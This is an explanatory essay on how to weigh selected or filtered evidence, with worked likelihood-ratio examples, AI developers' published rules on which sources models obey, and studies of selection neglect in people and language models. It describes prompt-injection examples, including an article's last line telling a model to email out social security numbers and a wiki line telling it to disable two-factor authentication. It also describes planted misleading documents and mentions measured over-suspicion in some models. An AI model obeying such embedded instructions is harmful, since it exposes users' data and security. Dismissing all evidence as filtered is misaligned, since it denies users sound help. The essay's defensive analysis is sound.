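Often the receiver cannot list the rules, but she can put a number on one worry, that she would have received this report whatever the truth was. Call the probability of that e. It can be well above zero even if the sender never lies, since a company with enough customers will always have a happy one to quote. Otherwise, the sender makes the report with probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false. Then

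likelihood ratio = (e + (1 − e)a) / (e + (1 − e)b)

The top of this fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least e, so the ratio is at most 1/e. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is 0.001, the ratio is 800 when the report is taken at face value. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the report would have appeared anyway (e = 0.05), the ratio falls to 0.81/0.051, or about 16.

| e | Likelihood ratio of the report | Ceiling, 1/e |
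|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | none |
| 0.001 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

More impressive evidence hardly helps. If b were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the ratio at e = 0.05 would rise only from 15.9 to 16.2. The receiver would do better to work on reducing e. If e differs between true and false hypotheses, the ceiling depends only on its value for false ones, because that value keeps the denominator away from zero.

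More reports from the same sender may not help either. Suppose he reports on ten tests, all favourable. A sender who always reports good news would certainly produce this record, while an honest one would do so only 11 per cent of the time even if the hypothesis were true, because a true hypothesis fails one test in five. The ratio for the ten reports is about 3, which is less than for the first one alone. A second sender is much more useful if his reasons for reporting are independent of the first one's. One favourable report from each gives a combined ratio of about 250.

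The receiver can estimate e from a source's record. Suppose she starts by treating every rate of supporting false claims, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, and then finds that the source supported none of n claims that turned out to be false. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that it will support the next false claim is 1/(n + 2), so its support can have a ratio of at most n + 2. After twenty false claims, the ratio can be at most 22. If the record is all she has to go on, she needs to see about 800 false claims before a ratio of 800 is possible. A patient sender can also build up a good record on small matters in order to use it on a large one.

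### What an agent can do about it

Working out a discount is only one way to respond. Suppose an AI agent has to choose a software supplier for a company, and one supplier sends it six customer reviews, all genuine and very positive. The agent has at least seven options.

| What the agent does | What this costs | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reviews | Any information they contain | Whoever gains from the agent's default choice, such as the present supplier |
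| Discounts them | Good suppliers with few customers lose out | A supplier with plenty more reviews to send |
| Contacts some customers at random | Time, and a small sample is noisy | A supplier who provides the list of customers to choose from |
| Asks what the supplier left out | Another exchange, and work for honest suppliers | A supplier who took care never to find out |
| Asks a rival supplier | A second biased report to read | Two suppliers with the same fault, or one owner behind both |
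| Counts only tests announced in advance | Delay, and the loss of all existing evidence | A supplier who has tried many tests privately and announces one he knows he will pass |
| Signs for a month instead of five years | A higher price, and a second decision later | A supplier who performs well until the long contract |

Even a small random sample is valuable evidence. Suppose a good supplier satisfies 90 per cent of his customers and a bad one satisfies 60 per cent. If the agent itself picks ten customers at random and nine are satisfied, the likelihood ratio in favour of the supplier being good is (0.9/0.6)⁹ × (0.1/0.4), or about 9.6. A supplier with 200 customers can find six satisfied ones whether he is good or bad, so six glowing reviews that he chooses have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

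A question works best if it is yes-or-no, such as whether more than 20 customers left last year, and the supplier has to answer truthfully. If he may decline, the agent must again interpret his silence. When only two suppliers are competing, the rival is a good source of unfavorable facts about the first. Yudkowsky rates two opposed arguers as almost as good as one curious inquirer, at least when there are only two boxes to choose between.

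The short contract is different because it gives the agent no new information. An action that gains G if a claim is true and loses L if it is false is worth taking only when the odds on the claim are better than L to G. If the agent starts at even odds and e is 0.05, no single report can take it past 20 to 1. However convincing the report is, the agent should never rely on it alone to justify an action that could lose 100 times as much as it could gain. A reversible action has a smaller L, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

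### Senders who know the discount

A discount that is right for today's senders may be wrong once they find out about it. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and wants odds of 10 to 1 before it signs. If it takes each glowing review at face value and multiplies the odds by 1.5, it needs six reviews. Its developers notice that suppliers choose their reviews, so they have it count each one at half weight. The agent then multiplies the odds by only √1.5, or about 1.22, per review and needs twelve.

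A bad supplier with 200 customers has about 120 satisfied ones, so he can send twelve reviews as easily as six, and the discount doesn't stop him. It does exclude a new supplier with only eight customers, even though all eight are satisfied and their reviews give a ratio of nearly 26. The agent should instead ask how many reviews each supplier had to choose from.

A supplier cannot get past the 1/e ceiling by sending more reviews, but e itself can change. If agents everywhere treat some certificate as having a ratio of 16, more suppliers will have reason to get one by any means available. If e rises from 0.05 to 0.2 as a result, the ratio falls to 4.2, and agents that still use the old figure will overvalue the certificate. The discount therefore has to remain accurate after senders have responded to it.

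For this reason an agent may do better to commit to a policy before it sees any evidence, like the judge who bound herself to convict only when guilt was 90 per cent probable. It may even gain by refusing to look. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to buy a program that is worth 1 to the company if it works and −1 if it doesn't. The supplier has one week to prepare, and he can spend it in either of two ways:

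- He fixes bugs. The program then works with probability 0.9. He has time to record only one demonstration, which goes well if and only if the program works.
- He records demonstrations until one goes well. He is then certain to have a good one to show, but the program works with probability 0.6.

He earns 1 from a sale, minus 0.2 in support costs if the program doesn't work. How he uses the week depends on what he expects the agent to do.

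| The agent's policy | He earns by fixing bugs | He earns by recording | Average gain to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys without watching the demonstration | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.8 |
| Watches it, and buys if it goes well | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Runs its own trial, and buys if the program works | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

If the supplier knows the agent will watch, he records demonstrations, and the company's gain falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The agent reasons correctly. It knows the demonstration would have gone well in any case, and it buys because a program with a 60 per cent chance of working is still worth having.

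The agent also can't watch the demonstration and resolve to buy whatever happens. If the supplier had fixed the bugs and the one demonstration went badly, that would prove the program broken, and an agent free to choose would refuse to buy. The supplier can foresee this and won't take the risk. The agent has to bind itself in advance, and the simplest way is not to watch. If the agent can run its own trial, that is better still, because the supplier then has to make the program work.

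The result depends on the supplier having only a weak reason to care about quality. If support cost him 0.3 instead of 0.2, he would fix the bugs even for an agent that watches, and watching would raise the company's gain to 0.9.

Commitment can also reduce the amount of checking needed. Suppose a supplier gains 1 by hiding a serious complaint and loses 9 in future business if the agent discovers it. He will be honest if the agent investigates more than one in ten suppliers at random. But once all the suppliers are honest, investigations find nothing, so an agent that decides case by case will be tempted to stop.

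An AI agent is in some ways well placed to commit to a policy, because its developers can set the policy in training and publish it, and many copies can follow it. But a sender can experiment on one copy in private until he finds something that persuades it, then use that on all the others.

### Dismissing everything as filtered

Yudkowsky warns against using knowledge of selection as a "Fully General Counterargument", an excuse to reject any evidence one dislikes because somebody selected it. Almost all evidence from other people is selected to some degree, so the excuse is almost always available. Researchers have measured similar over-suspicion in some language models.

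Even if a report had a 50 per cent chance of appearing anyway, the one in the earlier table still has a ratio of 1.8. To give it no weight, the receiver has to believe that it was just as likely to reach her if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. That is sometimes the case, as it was with the six reviews, but she needs a reason to think so.

The damage is worse if she uses the excuse only on one side. Suppose ten flips of the coin give five heads and five tails, and two opposed speakers between them report every flip. If she accepts the heads but rejects the tails because she considers the second speaker biased, she ends up at 32 to 1 in favour of heads, even though the ten flips favour neither side. The speakers' selections cancelled out, so the error comes from her own selection.

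For Yudkowsky, how much to discount a one-sided argument depends on whether the listener already knows the subject. Someone annoyed by a contrary argument has usually taken a side already and probably knows that side's best arguments. If the arguer leaves them out, she has no reason to infer that her side has other points she hasn't heard, so she should give the facts he mentions their full weight. As Yudkowsky puts it, "A blue stamp on box B is still evidence". But if she is new to the subject and has heard only one side, she should be wary.

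In the coin example, suppose the receiver has already watched seven of the ten flips, all tails, which puts the odds on the heads-favouring coin at 1 to 128. The man who lists every head then tells her that the other three were heads. For someone who had seen none of the flips, his list would have a likelihood ratio of 1/16, because it implies seven tails. The receiver has already counted those tails, so for her the ratio is 8, and her odds should rise to 1 to 16. If she used 1/16, she would count the tails twice and end up at 1 to 2,048.

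Listening to a hostile source can also strengthen a person's existing beliefs. Yudkowsky remarks that, in a way, nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. If motivated opponents have searched for years and their best points are weak, there are probably no strong ones.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI first, then the developer of the application, then the user. Web pages, the output of other programs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up delegates some to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in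 the version of 29 October 2026, which also lists manipulation by third parties among its three main sources of risk.

Enough volume can overcome a discount, but not this rule. A web page that repeats a command a hundred times has no more authority than one that gives it once, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But the rule only governs which commands an agent obeys. The six glowing reviews contain no commands, so they can still lead an agent to the wrong supplier. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company also clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That does not cover selected evidence like the reviews, which are all true.

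Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing reports from facts. Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as orders. If another AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval. When Claude cannot verify who is writing to it, Anthropic suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the policy that would work best across all of them. This is close to averaging over possible senders, and Claude chooses a policy instead of a single reply, as the theory of commitment recommends.

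OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to resist some arguments, even persuasive ones. OpenAI wants its models to generally refuse to argue, on moral or logical grounds, about how higher-level instructions apply to what they are doing. Anthropic gives Claude a short list of absolute prohibitions. Claude may find an argument for breaking one interesting and plausible, but should still decline.

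Selection is a good reason for this rule. Suppose a real exception to a prohibition arises in one conversation in 10,000, and the user then has a strong argument for it half the time. Suppose also that one conversation in 100 involves an attacker, who finds an equally strong argument one time in five. A model that hears such an argument is 40 times as likely to be talking to an attacker as to someone with a real exception. The model will still be wrong to refuse in the one case in 41 where the exception is real. That is easier to accept for a few prohibitions against disasters than for everyday instructions, which OpenAI's broader rule also covers.

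When a model cannot tell where an instruction came from, OpenAI wants it to ask before doing anything risky. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and send any matches to an outside address. The model should write the summary and ask whether the user meant to include that line. In another example, a company's internal wiki includes an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The user told the model to follow the wiki, but the model should check first, because a real IT department probably wouldn't write that.

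OpenAI also recognises that too many trivial requests for confirmation could get users into the habit of approving everything. A user who approves everything has an e of 1, and her approval is no evidence that she wants the action.

OpenAI's preference for reversible actions fits the calculation with L and G. For example, a model asked to delete old promotional emails might offer to archive them instead. Mowshowitz reports, with some regret, that the new version lets users override this principle, which nobody could do before. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* applies similar reasoning to attacks. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party. OpenAI aims to prevent dangerous actions from happening silently, which limits the loss even if the agent has misjudged its source.

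A model's own context may also be selected evidence. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software drops part of it and prioritises the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know what is missing. The latest Model Spec has a new section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. However, Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points out that the document describes intended behaviour, and that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

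## Selection neglect in people and language models

A receiver can discount for selection only if it occurs to her that something may be missing. Selection neglect means treating selected evidence as if it were a representative sample. In experiments, many people do this even when they know the exact selection rule. In other kinds of tests, language models also have trouble with missing evidence.

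A receiver may also correct for selection only partly. If she is estimating an average, we can write her guess as

guess = (1 − χ) × correct estimate + χ × average of what she can see

The parameter χ (chi) measures her neglect. It is 0 if she corrects fully and 1 if she simply averages the evidence in front of her.

### Six draws, some of them hidden

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) measured χ in a laboratory at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and the subject had to estimate their average. She first saw one of the six, chosen at random, and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised source then showed her some of the other five. If she had guessed "above", it showed every remaining number above 100, and added low numbers only if there were fewer than three high ones. If she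 had guessed "below", it did the reverse. Enke explained this rule to the subjects, checked that they understood it, and paid them for accuracy.

Suppose her first draw is 130, she guesses "above", and the source shows her 110, 150 and 130. The four numbers she can see average 130. But the source never hides a high draw from someone who guessed "above", so the two missing draws must both be 50, 70 or 90, and she should expect 70 for each. The correct estimate is (130 + 110 + 150 + 130 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110. In general,

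error = χ × share of draws hidden × (average of visible draws − expected average of hidden draws)

With full neglect, this gives 1 × 2/6 × (130 − 70) = 20.

In one of Enke's actual tasks, the visible draws were 150, 110, 150 and 110, which again give 130 if the subject ignores the hidden draws and 110 if she accounts for them. The median guess was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 for each hidden draw, which a careful subject could have worked out. Their median guess was 110. The control group could do the averaging, so the other subjects' error came from how they handled the draws they did not see. In all eight tasks, the average guess was closer to full neglect than the control group's, and χ averaged about 0.5. The mistake lowered expected earnings from €10.32 to €6.33.

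Few people consistently corrected halfway, even though the average was 0.5. For each subject in this experiment and two close variants, Enke found the value of χ that fitted the largest number of that subject's guesses. For 60 per cent of subjects, it was about 0 or about 1. About half of the subjects made guesses that fitted one value in at least three tasks, and for 87 per cent of those subjects the value was 0 or 1. The others changed their approach from task to task, though they also leaned towards neglect, with an average χ of about 0.35.

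### Why people forget the hidden draws

Three further versions of the experiment suggest that many people never thought about the hidden draws at all. The neglectful subjects may instead have known about these draws but been unable to work out what to do with them. The median guess of 120 fits this explanation, because someone who remembered both hidden draws and gave each the overall average of 100 would get the same answer. However, nearly 80 per cent of subjects answered correctly when Enke asked them for the likely average of ten draws that were all above 100, or all below it.

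One version of the experiment had no selection. Subjects had to estimate the average of eight draws after seeing four of them, picked at random. They should have counted each unseen draw as 100, so if the four they saw averaged 130, the right answer was 115. Someone whose only difficulty was with selection would get this right. But many subjects averaged only the four numbers they saw, and the spread of χ was statistically indistinguishable from the spread in the original experiment.

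Another version made the arithmetic harder without making the correction harder. In the simple condition, every draw was 70 or 130. In the complex condition, the low draws were still 70, but the high ones could be 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 or 150. In both conditions, a subject who guessed "above" therefore knew that every hidden draw was a 70. The harder arithmetic still raised χ by 0.2 to 0.3. χ fell by about as much when Enke kept the complex numbers but cut the number of draws from six to two. Harder arithmetic on the visible draws apparently leaves people with less attention for the hidden ones.

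Finally, Enke added a one-line hint to the instructions and the screen, telling subjects to also pay attention to the draws that the source did not show. The median χ fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. This is a large effect for one sentence, but the experimenter knew that draws were missing and wanted subjects to notice, while a salesman has no reason to provide such a hint.

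Feedback helped much less. Subjects who first did six similar tasks and learned the right answer after each pair neglected the hidden draws as much as anyone else. Repeated feedback might have helped the trusting receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's study, but a few rounds are evidently not always enough.

### Learning from other people's choices

Other people's decisions often filter the evidence. Someone thinking of opening a restaurant can ask the owners of existing restaurants how business is going, but nobody can tell her how the restaurants that sensible people decided not to open would have done.

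In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) turned this problem into an investment game. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. The investor sees only one of the dice before deciding whether to invest. She also has a record of past projects, which lists the value of that die and whether the project succeeded. The record covers only projects that somebody invested in, and those investors may have seen a different die.

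Suppose her die shows 7. The other two must add up to at least 15, which happens 21 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the earlier investors each saw one of the other dice and invested only if it showed 8 or more. Then half of the recorded projects with a 7 on her die succeeded. If she relies on the record, she will think success is more than twice as likely as it is. She doesn't need the record, since she knows the rule and can calculate the 21 per cent herself.

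The participants also knew the rule, but they relied heavily on the record and invested too readily. The bias disappeared when investors could recognise what had led their predecessors to invest. In the example, if everyone looks at the same die, the projects in the record with a 7 on that die are an ordinary sample of such projects. The naive players' bias got worse when a computer that invested correctly replaced one in three human players. If the earlier investors in the example become more careful and wait for a 9, the success rate in the record rises from 50 to 55 per cent, which makes investing look safer to anyone who copies them.

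In a second, online experiment, Barron and colleagues compared people's investments with their choices in two lotteries with stated probabilities. One lottery used the correct probabilities, and the other used those that a naive reader would take from the record. An overwhelming majority of participants invested at least partly as the naive reader would. A simpler rule for success reduced the bias but did not remove it. Barron and colleagues point out that such investors would look overconfident, though their only mistake is in how they read the record. They also cite Koehler and Mercer (2009), who found that neither expert nor novice investors allowed for the fact that mutual fund companies advertise only their best-performing funds.

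The receiver's own choices can also shape her sample. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) describes an experiment in which a subject and two computers vote in each of 100 rounds on whether a company should invest in project A or B. A pays 5 if it is good and 1 if it is bad. B pays an amount she sees before she votes. She finds out whether A was good only if the majority chose it. In the treatment with selection, the computers have some information about A, so the A projects that go ahead are better than average.

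Her vote changes the outcome only when the computers disagree, so she should judge A by those rounds alone. Suppose that half of all A projects are good, that each computer votes for 90 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones, and that she always votes for A. Of 100 good projects and 100 bad ones, 99 good and 75 bad go ahead, so she sees a success rate of 57 per cent. But her vote decides the outcome for only 18 good projects and 50 bad ones, a success rate of 26 per cent. A is worth 3.28 on average across all the projects she sees, but only 2.06 across those her vote decides, so she would do better to vote for B if it pays 3.

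Esponda and Vespa did not tell subjects how often A was good or how often the computers were wrong, but they showed them the full history of rounds on the screen. Even so, essentially nobody corrected properly for selection, and subjects chose A too often. The median subject did give about three times as much weight to rounds in which her vote had been decisive, apparently without understanding why she should. This improved her choices only a little, because her vote decided only about a third of the rounds. In some earlier experiments that told subjects the probabilities, nearly half of them got such problems right, so a hundred rounds of experience do not seem to be a good substitute for that information.

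### Whether language models notice a gap

A receiver has to notice that evidence is missing and work out what its absence implies. Most of Enke's subjects could work out the implication once a hint had helped them notice the gap. Researchers have tended to test language models on only one of these two steps.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested only whether models notice missing text. They gave each model a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. The F1 scores below combine the share of missing lines that the model found with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing, and a perfect score is 100.

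| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short program could do this task perfectly. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The comparison with added text is more informative. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from another source instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code.

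Letting models reason before answering raised scores by only 7.9 per cent on average. Marking each gap with a "missing line" placeholder helped much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1-mini from 35.5 to 52.1. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss gaps because attention, the mechanism by which a model looks up earlier parts of its input, has nothing to look up where a line was removed. Their placeholder resembles Enke's hint but reveals more, since it shows exactly where every gap is.

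Someone checking a document for omissions can't insert placeholders without knowing where the gaps are. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI "scribes" draft notes of consultations and a second model often checks each note against the transcript. They made flawed copies of accurate notes by removing, adding or altering one fact in each, then tested eight versions of a judge built on a GPT model. The judges scored the flawed copy below the accurate note 79 to 94 per cent of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact was missing, where guessing would score 50. Fox works for the company Composo, and the study also tested a judge that Composo itself uses, which did no better on omissions.

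Rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and letting a program optimise the prompt all failed to produce a useful detector. Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of asking whether anything was missing. They did this both with a series of separate calls to the model and with a single long prompt that allowed it to reason.

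| Method | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Lists facts, then checks each in a separate call | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9 | 0.8 |
| Lists and checks facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6 | 0.7 |

The ratios, calculated from the flag rates, compare the hypothesis that the note omits something with the hypothesis that it is complete. A flag from either of the better methods is good evidence of an omission. A pass is only weak evidence that the note is complete, because even these methods pass most notes that have omissions. They did better on the most clinically important omissions, catching 40 per cent with separate calls and 59 per cent with the single prompt. They caught almost no omissions when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

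When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they saw only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. The ordinary judges also had to answer without reasoning first. Letting one judge reason raised its success at picking out the note with the omission from 57 to 67 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for listing and checking. Doctors may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. In a different study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors.

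### When absence means "no"

A model that notices missing evidence still has to decide what its absence shows. Suppose somebody asks whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles given to the model contains it. The answer is no if the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if they are the top 20 results of a search or a complete index of only the main track. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 pairs of such problems. The problems in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the source's coverage. A model that always answers "no", or always answers "unknown", therefore gets one problem in each pair wrong.

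Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models. The first three columns of figures give the models' results without any explanation of the task. For the last column, they explained the rule and told the models to reason step by step.

| Model | Says "no" when the source is incomplete | Says "unknown" when it is complete | Both members of a pair right | Both right, with rule and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
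| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% | 70.9% |

The models did worst when the wording didn't say whether the list was complete and they had to infer this from the kind of source. Under the main prompts, they answered at least 82 per cent of these problems correctly when the source was complete, but at most 28 per cent when it was partial. They usually treated the list as complete, much as Enke's neglectful subjects did. Min and colleagues found a similar pattern with real conference proceedings. With the rule and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 98 per cent of the time that an index of one collection could not settle a question about two. When it saw only some of the titles from both collections, it recognised the problem 28 per cent of the time.

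Telling a model to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one mistake with another. It cut Qwen's unjustified "no" answers from 26.9 to 13.0 per cent, but raised its unjustified "unknown" answers from 13.2 to 30.6 per cent. When models had to write down what the question and the source each covered before answering, their errors most often began with the description of the source, which a general instruction to be cautious doesn't correct.

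This benchmark comes closer than the omission tests to measuring inference from selected evidence, though it allows only two answers. If a list includes each relevant item with probability c, then the likelihood ratio of not finding the item, comparing the hypothesis that it exists with the hypothesis that it doesn't, is

P(not listed | exists) / P(not listed | does not exist) = (1 − c)/1 = 1 − c

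A complete list has c = 1, so absence rules the item out. Absence from a list that is 95 per cent complete gives a likelihood ratio of 1/20, which is strong evidence against the item, but the benchmark would still count "unknown" as the right answer. Measuring whether a model updates its probability by the right amount requires problems with exact posteriors. The lists are also incomplete for innocent reasons, so the benchmark doesn't test reasoning about what somebody might have wanted to leave out.

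### True documents that answer another question

Search agents, which look for documents and answer from what they find, can go wrong even when every document is true and nothing is missing. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) slightly altered questions from existing benchmarks so that the answers changed. They wrote accurate documents answering the altered questions and added them to the material the agent could search. For example, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture finds a true statement about which film the presenters first announced by mistake, and answers with that film.

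Zhang and colleagues tested agents built on Tongyi DeepResearch, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash on four benchmarks. The extra documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest fall was 17.3 points, from 69.3 to 52.0 per cent, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points there, perhaps because it rarely opened the planted documents. It did so in 2 of 100 runs examined, compared with 74 for Tongyi. On another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0 to 52.3 per cent. In at least one case, it used the answer to the altered question as a clue to the original one.

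Zhang and colleagues' documents resemble filtered evidence in that they are true and were chosen to mislead. The agent can avoid the mistake without reasoning about a sender, however, because the documents do not support the wrong answer to the original question. The seller's blue stamp was real evidence about the box for sale, whereas these documents are like a stamp on the other box, and the buyer needs only to notice which box it is on. Accordingly, Zhang and colleagues tried having GPT-5 mini keep the original question fixed and state exactly what each document supported. This reduced how often it gave the planted answer from 20.7 to 14.3 per cent, though its accuracy with the documents present rose by less than two points.

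A seller could exploit this weakness without lying, by publishing accurate pages that closely match customers' searches but describe products that fail one of the customers' requirements.

Tests that plant false documents instead measure whether an agent checks a claim against other evidence, and their effects are much larger. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one misleading document raised the share of research reports endorsing a false conclusion from zero to 54.7 per cent on average. In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents had to piece together an answer from business records, and one false summary cut the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4's accuracy, for example, fell from 81.7 to 15.7 per cent.

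When GPT-5.4 was given all the records at once alongside the false summary, it could usually tell that the summary was wrong, and it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. When it had to search for the records itself, it ran an average of 4.5 searches with the summary and 7.1 without it, and found a complete set of supporting records in 16 runs with the summary and 45 without it. The summary also affected which true evidence the agent saw, because an agent that already had an answer tended to stop searching sooner.

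## Weighing the speaker's motive: tests of language models

A receiver who has noticed that something may be missing still has to ask what the speaker wanted her to believe. Motivational vigilance means adjusting how much a message influences one's beliefs, based on the speaker's intentions and incentives. Psychologists distinguish it from vigilance about competence, which concerns whether the speaker knows the subject. The tests of missing lines and incomplete lists could not measure motivational vigilance, because nobody in them had anything to gain.

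### A model of the interested adviser

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, worked out how a rational listener should treat advice from someone with interests of his own. The speaker considers what each action would be worth to the listener, R_L, and to himself, R_S, and combines them:

joint reward = λ × R_L + (1 − λ) × R_S

The weight λ is the speaker's benevolence, which runs from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). He expects the listener to take him at his word, and he is more likely to recommend an action the higher its joint reward. The listener uses this selection rule, which follows from his motives, to work backwards to the likelihood ratio of his recommendation.

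Suppose he recommends credit card A over card B. One of them is worth 1 more to her than the other, and at the start she has no idea which. Card A may also pay him a referral bonus worth 1 to him. If d is the joint reward of A minus that of B, he recommends A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−4d))

where the 4 sets how reliably he picks the option he prefers. With λ = 0.5 and no bonus, d is 0.5 if A is the better card and −0.5 if it is the worse one, so he recommends A 88 or 12 per cent of the time, for a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The bonus changes d to 1 or 0. He then recommends A 98 or 50 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to about 2.

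| His benevolence, λ | Her probability that A is better, if he gets no bonus | The same, if he gets a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The bonus makes the most difference in the middle row. It would hardly sway a devoted speaker, and a selfish one is of little use even without it, because he barely cares which card she gets.

An incentive can also be a reason to trust the speaker. If the selfish speaker earns exactly what the listener earns from the card, d is 1 or −1 for any value of λ, and the listener's probability rises to 0.98.

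*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) describes two larger tests of this model, with 626 and 555 people. Participants imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or their partner had recommended a card, for a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Other versions concerned a house and a medical prescription. In the first test, the average ratings for the 16 combinations correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. The fit is very close, but the researchers had fitted three of the model's parameters to the same data, and averages can hide a lot of disagreement between individuals. When speaker and listener shared the pay-off, higher incentives raised people's trust. The model predicts this increase, whereas a simple rule of distrusting anyone with an incentive would not.

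In an earlier experiment with 77 participants, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths found that a stranger's recommendation could push ratings of the card below neutral, which is further than the table allows. This would make sense if companies pay the biggest bonuses for cards that would not sell otherwise, because the bonus would then be evidence about the card as well as the speaker.

The model is limited as a standard because its speaker expects a naive listener, whereas senders in disclosure games expect the receiver to discount what they say. A salesman who expected his advice to be discounted might first recommend something that earns him nothing, to look disinterested. The model's vigilant listener would not detect this tactic.

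### From vignettes to real advertisements

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, ran three experiments, each less artificial than the last. The first tested whether models treat advice differently from information not meant for them. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers. After guessing, she either received a number the first player had chosen to send her or spied on the first player's actual answer. She could then revise her guess.

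GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do, and further when the players shared rewards than when they competed. When the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60 per cent of the way, whereas people moved 34 per cent of the way towards advice and 37 per cent towards spied answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning can amplify trust. But the models also had more reason than people to rely on a player with a clearer view, because their first guesses were right only 16 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people.

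The second experiment used the 16 speakers from the human studies. Each model rated the quality of the card, house or drug after each recommendation. In separate conversations, it rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each incentive would matter to him. Wu and colleagues put the ratings of the speakers and incentives into the rational model and compared its predictions with the quality ratings. A high correlation therefore shows that a model's trust follows from its own opinions of the speakers, whether or not those opinions are right.

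| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The three models trained to reason at length (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the larger models without that training. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the researchers addressed it as the person receiving the advice, but −0.14 in an assistant's usual role, when a user asked for its opinion of advice he had received.

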